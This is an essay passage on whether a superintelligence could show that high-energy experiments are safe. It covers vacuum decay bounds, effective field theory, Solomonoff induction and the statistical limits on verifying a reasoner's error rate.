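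Some evidence about strangelets and black holes avoids this problem. People on Earth could have lived to see another planet collapse, and none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years. The survival of white dwarfs, neutron stars and stars more than ten billion years old is stronger evidence. The evidence from planets is weaker if a collapsing planet could throw out particles that destroy the Earth, but this is less of a worry with distant stars.

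We could not see vacuum decay happening elsewhere, because its bubble would arrive at the same moment as the light from whatever it had destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date the Earth formed. If decay destroys a given region of space at a constant average rate of once per time τ, the region survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ were a billion years, a region would be about 55 times as likely to last for five billion years after the Big Bang as for nine billion. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early.

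To find out how early, Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date, based on simulations by Lineweaver and two colleagues, and multiplied it by the chance that each region had survived until then. They didn't need to know how long intelligent life takes to appear, because the wait lowers the chance of survival by the same factor for early and late planets, so it cancels out.

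The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if decay were frequent. This rules out an average time to decay, τ, below 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence. Natural catastrophes of this kind therefore happen at most about once in a billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed, from the report by Jaffe and colleagues, that natural events would trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. This gave them an upper limit of 10⁻¹² per year on the risk from accelerators.

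Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* identifies an error in the argument. If catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early. The formation date is informative only if a catastrophe could also have prevented the planet from forming. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not yet exist, and a stray black hole that arrived before the planet formed would probably be gone by the time it did.

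But the argument still works for vacuum decay, which would prevent any later planet from forming. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper thanks Kent for spotting loopholes and uses the formation date only for disasters that the ages of planets and stars cannot limit, notably vacuum decay. Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand. He wrote that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the work of Jaffe and colleagues supports only a factor of ten, which would make the limit 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

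Correcting for observer selection weakens the 1/N bound on vacuum decay by less than a factor of two. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the simple argument from survival allows up to about 7 expected decays in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, while Tegmark and Bostrom's limit, which includes this correction, allows about 12. This comparison is an inference from the published figures.

The greater drawback is that the method needs new assumptions. Tegmark and Bostrom list several, such as a constant rate of catastrophe and an accurate history of planet formation, and expect errors in them to change the result only by a small factor. Their method also depends on the Earth being a typical inhabited planet, and on life taking about as long to appear on planets that formed late as on those that formed early. Ord and colleagues note that the corrected estimate fails if either the reasoning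 about observers or the model of planet formation is wrong.

Not everyone adopted the correction. When Ellis and colleagues discussed vacuum decay three years later, they argued directly from the continued existence of the universe and did not mention observer selection.

### A thousand Higgs particles at once

The cosmic-ray argument covers only the kinds of collision that have happened naturally, and those may not include the kinds that could start a decay. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) examines what would set off a decay if the vacuum is metastable.

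The Higgs field has a value at every point in space. On the best current measurements, its potential energy rises with this value up to a peak at around 10¹⁰ GeV and falls beyond it, although the peak may lie at a much higher value or may not exist. To start a decay, something must push the field past the peak throughout a small bubble of space. If the bubble is too small, maintaining its edge takes more energy than is released inside, and it collapses.

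Let h₀ be the value of the Higgs field in the bubble, r₀ the bubble's radius and λ the strength of the field's self-interaction. The bubble grows only if h₀r₀√|λ| is at least about 1. It contains about 4π(h₀r₀)² Higgs particles, so the smallest bubble that can grow contains about 4π/|λ| of them, roughly 1,000. Giving each particle more energy does not reduce the number needed. The total energy is only about 500 joules, roughly what a 50-kilogram weight gains by falling one metre, but it has to fit into a space a few billion times smaller than a proton.

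Two colliding particles are very unlikely to produce this state, even with enough energy, because they would have to turn into about a thousand softer particles moving in step. Strumia finds that the chance is e raised to a negative power of order 1,000, comparable to the chance of spontaneous decay. Even on his most generous assumptions, fewer than e¹⁶⁰ cosmic-ray collisions have occurred at the relevant energies. If the chance per collision is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the expected total number of decays is below e⁻⁸⁴⁰.

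Physicists had found similar results in simpler models. According to Strumia, Voloshin showed that for a bubble with a thin wall, even a collision at the most effective energy reduces the exponent only to 16 per cent of its value for spontaneous decay. A Higgs bubble would have a thick wall, and in a model with thick walls Kuznetsov and Tinyakov found that collisions barely reduced the exponent.

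*High-energy limit of collision-induced false vacuum decay* (Demidov and Levkov, 2015) studied particle collisions at arbitrarily high energies in a model with only one dimension of space. The chance that a collision would cause decay rose with energy up to a threshold, then stopped rising while still exponentially small. Above the threshold, the colliding particles put only a fixed amount of energy into the bubble of new vacuum and kept the rest.

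These results agree well, but none is a complete calculation for the Higgs field. Demidov and Levkov reached the two-particle case by extrapolating from collisions of many particles, using a conjecture that other studies support. Strumia assumed simple shapes for the field and says such attempts cannot capture the full problem.

The natural record helps here because it includes two-particle collisions even if the theory is wrong about them. Cuspinera, Gregory and colleagues (2018), in *Higgs Vacuum Decay from Particle Collisions?*, describe one way the theory could be wrong. If space has extra dimensions, a collision might make a tiny black hole, and the strongly curved space around it could start vacuum decay before the black hole evaporated. They find that black holes made at colliders could not do this but that those made by cosmic rays might. Strumia thinks that decay triggered by small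 black holes is exponentially slow. Either way, cosmic rays have already collided a great many times at energies far above the LHC's.

There is no record of a thousand particles colliding at once. Strumia estimates that three-particle collisions at these energies may have happened if cosmic rays come from very compact sources. But his formula implies that, at 10¹⁰ GeV, each additional particle cuts the expected number of collisions by a factor of about 10⁴⁵, even in the most favourable case.

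The early universe does not fill this gap, although it was full of energetic particles. Strumia points out that heat also strengthens the barrier against decay, so the survival of a hot, disordered universe is little evidence that a cold, orderly group of Higgs particles would not trigger decay. Okun's reassurance therefore fails for such a state. Hut could answer Sakharov's objection for heavy nuclei, but cosmic rays provide no answer to it here.

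If someone built a machine to assemble such a state, N would be zero and the 1/N bound would set no limit. The theory predicts that the state would start a decay if the vacuum is metastable. To show that the machine was safe, a superintelligence would have to show either that the vacuum is stable or that the machine could not reach the critical state. It would have to rely on theory and laboratory measurements in either case, with no natural record to check its conclusion against.

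### What better astronomy could add

A superintelligence could learn much more from cosmic rays than physicists have so far, starting by finding where the most energetic ones come from. Physicists usually estimate the number of collisions by assuming that these rays are spread evenly through space. If they come from compact sources, they crowd together there and collide far more often. Strumia estimates that this could multiply the number of collisions by between 10⁶, for galaxy-sized regions around giant black holes, and 10⁵⁹, for newly collapsed neutron stars with very strong magnetic fields. Finding the sources could therefore replace the weak limit at 10¹¹ GeV with a strong one and extend the record to higher energies.

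It would also help to know what these cosmic rays are made of. In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut suggested studying their composition to sharpen the limits for heavy nuclei. Detectors have since recorded particles of up to 2 × 10¹¹ GeV, but it is still unclear whether they are protons or something heavier. An iron nucleus of that energy has less than 4 × 10⁹ GeV for each of its 56 protons and neutrons. If the particles are mostly protons, the record covers higher energies per proton or neutron, and if they are mostly iron, it is better evidence about machines that collide heavy nuclei.

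A better history of planet formation could not greatly strengthen the evidence from nature. Tegmark and Bostrom's lower limit on τ, the average time before a natural catastrophe destroys a planet, is already about a tenth of the age of the universe, and the universe is too young to support a much longer one. No telescope could show a vacuum decay elsewhere before it reached us. Better astronomy can show that natural collisions were more common than anyone had counted, but it cannot provide evidence about the effects of a kind of collision that has never happened in nature.

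A superintelligence could also design an experiment to match the natural record, for example by firing a beam at a stationary target so that any dangerous product would fly off as fast as one made by a cosmic ray. This would be expensive, because reaching the LHC's collision energy would take a beam of about 10⁸ GeV, some 14,000 times the energy of each LHC beam. Matching nature would also rule out experiments meant to create conditions that have never occurred naturally. For those, a superintelligence would have to decide how far to trust a theory beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

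## Can a reasoner put a limit on physics it has not discovered?

If nothing equivalent to the experiment has happened in nature, a reasoner has to rely on theory, which may leave out particles and forces that nobody has found. But there are limits on what that unknown physics could do. Physicists have a general argument that undiscovered heavy particles can have only small effects at energies well below their mass, and they can use it to estimate how small.

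### Effective field theory

An effective field theory describes particles and forces only up to a chosen energy. Heavier particles may exist above that energy, but they affect physics below it only through a few measurable constants and a series of ever smaller corrections.

Physicists have already seen this happen with the weak nuclear force. In 1934 Enrico Fermi described beta decay, a form of radioactivity, as four particles meeting at a point. In fact they exchange a heavy particle called the W boson, which physicists at CERN discovered only in 1983. Apart from numerical factors, the strength of the exchange depends on the W's mass M, on its coupling g (how strongly it interacts) and on the energy E that passes through it:

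g²/(M² − E²) = (g²/M²) × (1 + E²/M² + E⁴/M⁴ + …).

Fermi's theory keeps only the constant g²/M², which physicists could measure without knowing that the W existed. The first term it leaves out is E²/M². With M at about 80 GeV, that correction has these sizes:

| Energy exchanged | First correction |
|---|---|
| 0.001 GeV (typical of beta decay) | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 GeV | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 GeV | 0.01 |
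| 40 GeV | 0.25 |
| 80 GeV | 1 |

Fermi did not know about the W boson, so his theory of beta decay left it out. In beta decay, the resulting error is less than one part in a billion. At 40 GeV it would be a quarter of the answer, and at 80 GeV the series of corrections stops converging and the theory is useless.

The same reasoning applies to undiscovered particles. Whatever they are, they add terms divided by powers of the new energy scale, usually written Λ. If the numbers multiplying those terms are around 1, which physicists consider natural, an effect of size E²/Λ² is one part in 10,000 when E is a hundredth of Λ. Conversely, if a reasoner measures a process at 1,000 GeV to one part in 10,000 and finds no deviation, new physics of ordinary strength probably lies above about 100,000 GeV. Precise measurements at safe energies can therefore give some warning of new physics at higher energies.

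### The laws behind everyday life

Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, uses this reasoning to argue that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life. He means the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model with general relativity for weak gravity. He does not claim that physics is nearly finished, or that knowing about particles explains psychology.

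His everyday range runs up to 1 GeV per particle, which comfortably includes the nuclear reactions in the Sun. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 100 GeV per particle. The LHC's protons collide at much higher energies, but each proton's energy is divided among its constituents. If Λ is 100 GeV, a correction of size E²/Λ² is at most one part in 10,000 in the everyday range, and about one part in 10²⁰ for a chemical reaction at 10 electronvolts.

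That argument covers unknown changes in how the known particles behave. Carroll also uses crossing symmetry to rule out an unknown light particle that affects ordinary matter directly. Crossing symmetry is a property of quantum field theory that links the chance of two particles scattering off each other to the chance of creating one of them in a collision. If a particle X interacted with electrons, collisions between electrons and their antiparticles would also produce X. At CERN, physicists measured how quickly the Z boson decays, which depends on how many kinds of light particle it can decay into. The result corresponds to 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino, and the Standard Model has three. This rules out an unknown particle that is lighter than half the Z's mass and interacts as strongly as a neutrino. Even neutrinos barely affect us. About 10²¹ of them pass through a human body in a lifetime,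 and roughly one interacts with an atom.

Colliders could have missed heavier particles, but these would have to be rare, or their total mass would exceed astronomers' limits on dark matter. A new long-range force is also possible, but experiments show that it would have to be weaker than gravity at distances above a tenth of a millimetre, and gravity between human-sized objects is already negligible.

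*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, raises the possibility that leading thinkers could have made Carroll's claim at almost any time in history. The ancient Greeks probably believed that they understood everyday physics, and so did physicists after Newton. Carroll answers that Newton's law of gravity gave no indication of where it would fail. It might have failed for strong gravity (as it did), for very weak gravity, or for antimatter. An effective field theory has a stated range, and its corrections grow in a known way towards the edge. This is a real difference, but it holds only if the world obeys the rules of quantum field theory.

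According to Carroll, those rules assume that quantum mechanics and special relativity hold, that widely separated experiments do not affect each other, and that the world contains something like particles at low energies. Steven Weinberg argued that any theory meeting these conditions will look like a quantum field theory at low energies, but he called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. It also fails for strong gravitational fields, such as those of black holes. *Spacetime emergence* (2024) raises the related concern that physicists often call a theory "effective" even when no quantum field theory justifies the term. According to *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*, the deeper theory beneath the Standard Model may not be a field theory at all. There may also be no final theory, only an endless series of effective ones, in which case even a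 superintelligence would always have more physics to discover.

Carroll's argument is enough to assess the safety of experiments within the tested range. A superintelligence could use it to show that an unfamiliar chemical reaction would not reveal a new force, because the reaction's energies are tiny and the argument's assumptions have survived very precise tests. But Carroll explicitly excludes high-energy accelerators, the machines people have worried about, from the everyday range.

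### Closer to the new scale

Fermi's theory gives probabilities greater than 1 for collisions above several hundred GeV, so something new had to appear by that energy. This set only an upper limit on the energy at which the theory would fail, and it failed well below that limit, at 80 GeV, where the W boson appeared.

The Core Theory has a similar limit near the Planck scale, about 10¹⁹ GeV, where the quantum effects of gravity should become strong. New physics must appear by that point, but it could appear at any energy above those already tested, a range of about 17 powers of ten.

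Low-energy measurements also can't determine a new particle's mass M by themselves, because they give only the ratio g²/M², where g is the strength of its interactions. A heavy particle that interacts strongly and a lighter one that interacts weakly can produce the same ratio. A reasoner that assumes g is about 1 may therefore conclude that new physics lies far above the tested energies when a weakly interacting particle lies just above them. That particle might well be harmless, but a safety report that relied on the suppression factor would have used too high a value of Λ.

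### How distant physics could shorten the life of the vacuum

The lifetime of the vacuum is a harder case, because physics at very high energies can change it completely, even though the barrier against its decay lies at much lower energies.

If the vacuum is metastable, it can decay spontaneously through quantum tunnelling, in which the Higgs field crosses an energy barrier that it could not cross under classical physics. Physicists calculate the rate from a quantity called the action, S, which measures how hard the barrier is to cross. If R is the size of the most likely bubble and T the age of the universe, in matching units, the lifetime τ is roughly

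τ/T ≈ (R/T)⁴ × eˢ.

The lifetime depends exponentially on the action, S, so changing S by a few per cent can change the lifetime by dozens of powers of ten. For the Standard Model, S ≈ 8π²/(3|λ|), where λ is the strength of the Higgs field's self-interaction at very high energies. With λ = −0.01345, S is about 1,957.

Branchina and Messina (2013), in *Stability, Higgs Boson Mass and New Physics*, asked what new interactions at the Planck scale would do to this result. They added two terms to the Higgs potential:

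V = λφ⁴/4 + λ₆φ⁶/(6M²) + λ₈φ⁸/(8M⁴).

Here φ is the value of the Higgs field and M is now the Planck scale. When Branchina and Messina set λ₆ to −2 and λ₈ to 2.1, the predicted lifetime fell from about 10⁷¹⁴ times the age of the universe to about 5 × 10⁻²¹² times its age. By the usual reasoning, the added terms should hardly have mattered, because the potential becomes negative at a field value of around 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ GeV, where φ²/M² is less than 10⁻¹⁶.

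The earlier calculation had simplified the potential and included quantum corrections only from the Higgs field. *The lifetime of the electroweak vacuum and sensitivity to Planck scale physics* (Branchina, Messina and Sher, 2014) removed both simplifications. Adding the new terms, with the same values as before, lowered the action from 1,957 to 82 and the lifetime from 10⁶⁵⁵ to 10⁻²¹² times the age of the universe. In another example, from *Top mass determination, Higgs inflation, and vacuum stability* (2014), new terms also with couplings of ordinary size lowered the lifetime from 10⁶¹³ to 10⁻⁶⁴ times the age of the universe.

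Branchina and colleagues give two reasons why the suppression fails. First, in a bubble that can grow, the field at the centre has to go far beyond the barrier, to about 0.34 of the Planck scale in their calculation. There φ²/M² is no longer tiny, at about 0.12, and because λ is so small, the φ⁶ term is about eleven times as large as the original φ⁴ term. Second, the rules for counting powers of the new scale apply to small corrections around a known solution. The new terms create a different bubble with its own action, and its contribution to the decay rate is not a small correction to the old bubble's.

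Not all new physics has this effect. When Branchina and Messina made both added terms positive, the lifetime barely changed. The effect therefore depends on the signs of the new terms as well as their size, and nobody has measured either. Branchina and colleagues also conclude that more precise measurements of the Higgs and top masses could not settle whether the vacuum is stable, because stability depends on Planck-scale terms that those measurements do not reveal.

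Di Luzio, Isidori and Ridolfi (2015), in *Stability of the electroweak ground state in the Standard Model*, replied that the observation is correct but doesn't change the main conclusion. That conclusion is that the Standard Model's vacuum would last far longer than the present age of the universe, so the measured masses don't require new particles to stabilise it. This is a fair defence of the calculation as a guide for theorists. But a safety assessor needs to know how long the actual vacuum will last, and the observation that Di Luzio and colleagues accept bears directly on that question.

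Even within the Standard Model, the result depends heavily on how many levels of quantum corrections are included. Di Luzio and colleagues found an action of 772 with only the first level of corrections to λ, 1,704 after adding the second and 1,789 after adding the third. The small size of the last change is reassuring. *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity. With only first-level corrections throughout, the vacuum should have decayed long ago, which did not happen.

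Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017) made what may be the most complete calculation of the lifetime, in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*. They estimated it at 10¹⁶¹ years, and at more than 10⁶⁵ years with 95 per cent confidence. The older method had given an infinite decay rate at the first level of approximation, and physicists had cut off the infinity by hand. Andreassen and colleagues called this "a bit cavalier", given that the fate of the universe was at stake. They traced the problem to higher-level corrections that are larger than the lower-level ones, and found a way to add them all up. They note that tunnelling rates in quantum field theory are almost impossible to measure, so there is little chance of checking the method by experiment.

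Their 95 per cent covers uncertainty in the top quark's mass, the strength of the strong force and some of the theoretical corrections, but not the possibility that the Standard Model is incomplete at the energies that matter. In the terms of a safety report, 10⁶⁵ years belongs to the calculated risk, P(X|A), and Branchina and Messina's new terms belong to ¬A. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), a survey of 20 experts, shows how hard physicists find it to combine the two. The experts' estimates of the chance that the vacuum is metastable had a standard deviation of 33.7 percentage points. In 14 of the 20 explanations, respondents agreed that the Standard Model predicts metastability but thought the model was probably wrong, or liable to change, at such high energies.

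The universe's survival does help to limit undiscovered physics. The universe cannot have a lifetime of 10⁻²¹² times its present age, as Branchina and colleagues acknowledge, so the values they chose for λ₆ and λ₈ cannot be the real ones. *A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy problem* (2025) uses survival to set a lower limit on the action. If new particles seemed to make the vacuum decay too quickly, some further physics would have to change either λ or the shape of the potential.

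For bubbles of the size in the 2014 calculation, the formula above implies that S must be at least about 550, a figure inferred here from the published numbers. The universe's survival is therefore consistent with any action above that, including the Standard Model's 1,957. These actions allow a huge range of lifetimes, but the lower limit may be enough to establish safety. Strumia estimates that a two-particle collision is about as unlikely to trigger decay as the vacuum is to decay spontaneously. If that also held with the unknown terms included, the chance per collision would be around e⁻⁵⁵⁰, or 10⁻²³⁹. But Strumia worked with the Standard Model's potential, and nobody has shown that his result holds for every potential that lets the universe survive this long. A superintelligence might be able to prove it for a wide class of potentials, which would be far more useful than calculating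 the Standard Model lifetime more precisely.

### Unconceived alternatives

Branchina and Messina could write down the terms they were worried about, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford is concerned with theories that nobody has thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals, and that this method is reliable only if the true theory, or something close to it, is among the theories they considered. History suggests that it often wasn't, since scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence they had and that later scientists accepted.

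Stanford's main examples come from theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. He assumed that something in the parent's body must produce the matching feature in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

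One objection is that far more scientists work now than in Darwin's day, and they have searched much more widely for alternatives. Stanford replies that modern science may be less inventive in finding them, because funding bodies and peer reviewers favour work close to accepted ideas. This dispute matters less for a superintelligence, because Stanford's evidence concerns the limits of human imagination, which a machine that could generate and test millions of theories might not share. But the machine would still, like Kelvin, lack the evidence that would make the right theory worth considering.

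Another objection is that new theories usually preserve what their predecessors got right. Relativity gives almost the same answers as Newtonian mechanics for a thrown ball, and a safety argument only needs its theory to be adequate, even if it isn't true. Effective field theory explains why this happens. It gives good protection against undiscovered physics within the tested range, but outside that range a theory nobody has thought of could differ from current theory on any prediction.

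A safety assessor can also point out that most unconceived theories are probably harmless. This claim about P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster given a flaw, is plausible because a disaster requires fairly specific physics. Stanford's argument is a reason to raise P(¬A), but by itself it gives no reason to expect the missing theory to be dangerous. However, to estimate the share of dangerous theories, a reasoner needs some way of weighing theories it has never thought of.

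### A weight for every computable law

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do this. The reasoner writes all its observations as a string of 0s and 1s and considers every computer program that could generate such a string. It gives each program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs that conflict with its observations and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest. The programs include every law of nature that a computer could simulate, so the reasoner has no unconceived alternatives among laws of that kind.

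Solomonoff later proved that this reasoner learns remarkably well. Let mₜ be its probability that bit t will be a 1, and let μₜ be the true probability. If the shortest program that computes the true probabilities has K bits, then

Σ E[(mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (K ln 2)/2,

where E is the average over what might happen and the sum runs over the whole infinite future. Since the total is finite, the errors must eventually become small or rare. The reasoner does not need to know the true law in advance, or even what kind of law it is.

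The theorem limits the reasoner's total squared error, though, which is the wrong quantity for safety. If the true law takes 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. A single squared error can be at most 1, so the theorem leaves room for hundreds of complete mistakes, and it doesn't predict when they will happen. They are most likely when conditions change and programs that had always made the same predictions begin to make different ones, as might happen when someone switches on a new kind of collider. In most settings the reasoner would see its mistake, drop the programs that had predicted wrongly and do better next time, but it would not survive a mistake about vacuum decay.

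The theorem also allows a large error in a single step. If the true law is deterministic and makes disaster certain on the first run, a reasoner that gives disaster one chance in a million uses only about 20 of the 1,000 bits of error that the theorem allows in total.

The reasoner's answer also depends on the weights it started with. If two laws agree about everything anyone has observed and differ only about the new experiment, the evidence can't separate them, so the ratio of their probabilities is still the ratio of their starting weights. If the dangerous law is the safe one plus an exception that takes 20 bits to write, it is about a million times less probable. But program length depends on the programming language, and in a language that had the exception built in, the dangerous law could be the shorter one. Switching languages provably changes every program's length by at most a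 fixed number of bits, and that difference stops mattering over a long run of evidence. When no evidence bears on the new regime, though, the difference could decide the answer.

Nobody would seriously choose a language with "the world ends above 10¹⁰ GeV" as a basic command. A superintelligence could argue, as most scientists would, that arbitrary exceptions deserve little weight. But a dangerous law need not be an arbitrary exception. On the best current measurements, the Standard Model itself implies a metastable vacuum, and a law that made the vacuum stable might take longer to write.

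A real superintelligence could only approximate Solomonoff's probabilities. No computer can calculate them exactly, because it would have to know which programs will ever produce another bit. The theorem also assumes that some program computes nature's true probabilities, and its guarantee doesn't apply if no such program exists.

Even so, the ideal reasoner helps test how low anyone's estimate should go. If a deterministic dangerous law has predicted every observation correctly so far, its probability can only have risen from its starting weight as other programs failed. The reasoner can therefore never give such a law of K bits a probability below 2⁻ᴷ. That limit may be extremely small, but thinking harder will not get the reasoner below it without evidence that distinguishes the dangerous law from the safe ones.

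### When the safety case needs the experiment's result

The obvious source of that evidence is the experiment itself. This is Johnson's catch-22, in which a safety assessment needs the knowledge that the experiment is meant to supply. His examples are Hawking radiation and the number of dimensions, which determines how quickly a stable black hole would grow inside the Earth. On Giddings and Mangano's estimates, the hole would take billions of years to become a threat if there are nine or more dimensions, including time. With five, it might take only 300,000 years. The LHC was built partly to find out whether extra dimensions exist.

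If safety depended on the number of dimensions, the reasoner would need the experiment's result to show that the experiment was safe, and no amount of intelligence would remove that circularity. It could only learn the number in some safer way or postpone the experiment. But safety may not depend on the number. In every case that Giddings and Mangano considered, either black holes would grow too slowly to be dangerous or the survival of dense stars ruled out the danger. A physicist can therefore accept their conclusion that the LHC is safe without knowing how many dimensions there are.

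This is a good reply, and a superintelligence could apply it far more thoroughly than two physicists could. It could list thousands of theories consistent with existing data and check whether any of them predicts that the experiment would cause a disaster. If none did, the experiment would be safe whichever of those theories was true, and its result would distinguish between them.

The agreement covers only the theories on the list, however. Suppose, with invented figures, that every listed theory gives a risk of 10⁻¹², and that the reasoner is 99 per cent sure the truth is among them. If the risk is 10⁻⁴ in the other 1 per cent of cases, the total is

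(0.99 × 10⁻¹²) + (0.01 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

Almost all of the risk comes from theories not on the list. A longer list helps only if it raises the 99 per cent, and a reasoner can easily add a thousand variants of theories it already has without making the list much more complete.

The list for the LHC may not have been complete even by the standards of the time. Shortly before the machine was due to start, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that physicists still could not exclude a dangerous black hole. Johnson writes that Giddings and Mangano answered some of Plaga's arguments but not all. Plaga, who was outside the study, thought it had missed a case, though this doesn't show that he was right.

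This reply is also in tension with the reason for building such machines. Johnson quotes Dan Tovey, a physicist on one of the LHC's main experiments, who said that the best possible outcome would be that "we find something that nobody has predicted at all". Agreement among known theories is no evidence that such a discovery would be safe, because none of them predicts it.

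## Can a superintelligence know how often it is wrong?

A superintelligence might make only one serious mistake in a trillion arguments and still be unable to show that its error rate was below one in a million. Anyone deciding whether to run an experiment can use only the error rate that the evidence supports, because P(¬A), the probability that the safety argument fails, measures what that person has reason to believe.

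### Arguments about arguments

Ord and colleagues observe that only a higher-level argument can fully allow for the flaws in an argument. That higher-level argument needs another above it, and so on without end. A reader commenting on *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* compared this to correcting a map with a better map that has errors of its own.

An endless series can still have a small total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety argument gives a risk of 10⁻⁹ and has a 10⁻³ chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, a second argument gives a 10⁻³ chance of disaster, but has a 10⁻² chance of being flawed too. If both are flawed, a third argument gives a 10⁻² chance of disaster, and every higher level has the same figures as the third. In the last column, any case the reasoner has not yet examined counts as certain disaster.

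| Levels of argument | Risk estimated so far | Unexamined remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | up to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | up to 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ | up to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ | up to 10⁻⁹ |

The total converges to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The regress therefore does not by itself make the risk unknowable, but the estimate stays well above the original 10⁻⁹.

The remainder keeps shrinking only because each new argument is assumed to have a 99 per cent chance of being sound even after all the ones below it have failed. That assumption is hard to defend when one reasoner writes them all. Three failures in a row would suggest a fault in the reasoner, which would also write the fourth argument. If the chance of a mistake that makes every argument fail is 10⁻⁵, the remainder never falls below 10⁻⁵, however many arguments the reasoner adds. To show that such a mistake is less likely than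 that, the reasoner needs evidence besides its own arguments, such as a record of how often it has been right.

### Three billion answers without a mistake

The arithmetic that physicists apply to harmless cosmic-ray collisions also applies to a run of correct answers. If mistakes are independent, a perfect record on n questions supports an error rate below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To support a rate below 10⁻⁹, a reasoner would have to answer about three billion questions without a mistake, or about 4.7 billion with a single mistake. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which treats all error rates as equally likely at the start, a reasoner that has answered n questions perfectly has only about an even chance of getting the next n all right.

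In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight-control programs against such requirements. If a program has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

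Engineers cannot avoid impractically long tests by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves. In one experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input was 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug and less than 0.001 after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. Finding the last of these would mean running the program for about 340,000 years. Likewise, if a superintelligence's error rate had been falling steadily, it would take billions of trials to confirm that the trend continued to 10⁻⁹.

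Speed would help a superintelligence here. At a tenth of a second per question, one copy would answer three billion questions in about nine and a half years, and a thousand copies would do it in three and a half days. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system that receives one input a month would take 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. But a superintelligence would lack suitable questions. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives three conditions for drawing conclusions from a record with no failures: the software must not change, the later use must match the earlier use, and the testers must detect every failure.

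All three are hard to meet. Strictly speaking, testers would have to start counting again every time a superintelligence learned something that changed its reasoning. They would also need a nearly perfect answer key. If one in a million of its answers were wrong, a key to three billion questions would contain about 3,000 errors, and nobody could show an error rate far below one in a million without first correcting the key.

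For a physics experiment, the hardest condition to meet is that the test questions resemble the later use. Ord and colleagues mention a search procedure in the standard Java libraries that had a bug for nine years before anyone found it. The bug appeared only in searches of very large lists, so successful searches of shorter lists were no evidence about it. Physics questions with known answers come from conditions that physicists have already explored, so a perfect score on them would be weak evidence about a machine built to go beyond those conditions.

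A superintelligence could test itself on the history of science instead. Its operators could give a fresh copy only the evidence available in 1890, ask it for the age of the Earth, and see how much probability it assigned to an unknown source of heat. This seems the most relevant test available, but history offers perhaps a few hundred suitable cases. A perfect score on 300 of them would support an error rate below 1 per cent, a limit about ten million times higher than 10⁻⁹.

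### A checker that might be perfect

Bertolino and Strigini describe two extreme positions on how to assess critical software. The "statistical" position is that a claim of reliability has to rest on realistic testing or use, while the "perfectionist" position is that it has to rest on convincing signs that the software has no defects. For a very simple program, perfection may be easier to support than a statistical claim, even though it sounds bolder.

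Bev Littlewood and John Rushby describe a system with two channels. Channel A is complex and does the main work, while channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect and can shut the system down safely if A fails. Let p_A be the chance that A fails dangerously when it is needed, and p_B the chance that B has any flaw at all. The chance that the whole system fails is then at most p_A × p_B. This bound holds even if A and B fail on the same inputs, because it already assumes that a flawed B fails every time A does.

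In the example in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, both probabilities are 10⁻³, so their product is 10⁻⁶. But the designers may have misunderstood what the system was supposed to do, which would make both channels fail. In Britain's nuclear industry, nobody may claim that the chance of such a common-cause failure is below 10⁻⁵. Adding 10⁻⁵ to the product gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, more than nine-tenths of which comes from the common cause.

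A superintelligence that writes safety proofs would correspond to channel A, and a small proof checker to channel B. Their common cause of failure would be the specification gap between the theorem and the claim people need to be true. Even if engineers made the checker extremely trustworthy, most of the risk could remain.

### From confidence to a usable number

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is nearly sure of a strong claim and wants to know what risk it would be safe to assume. The expert believes with probability 1 − x that a system's failure rate is at most y, and says nothing about how bad the rate is otherwise. In the worst case it is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure is then

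(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

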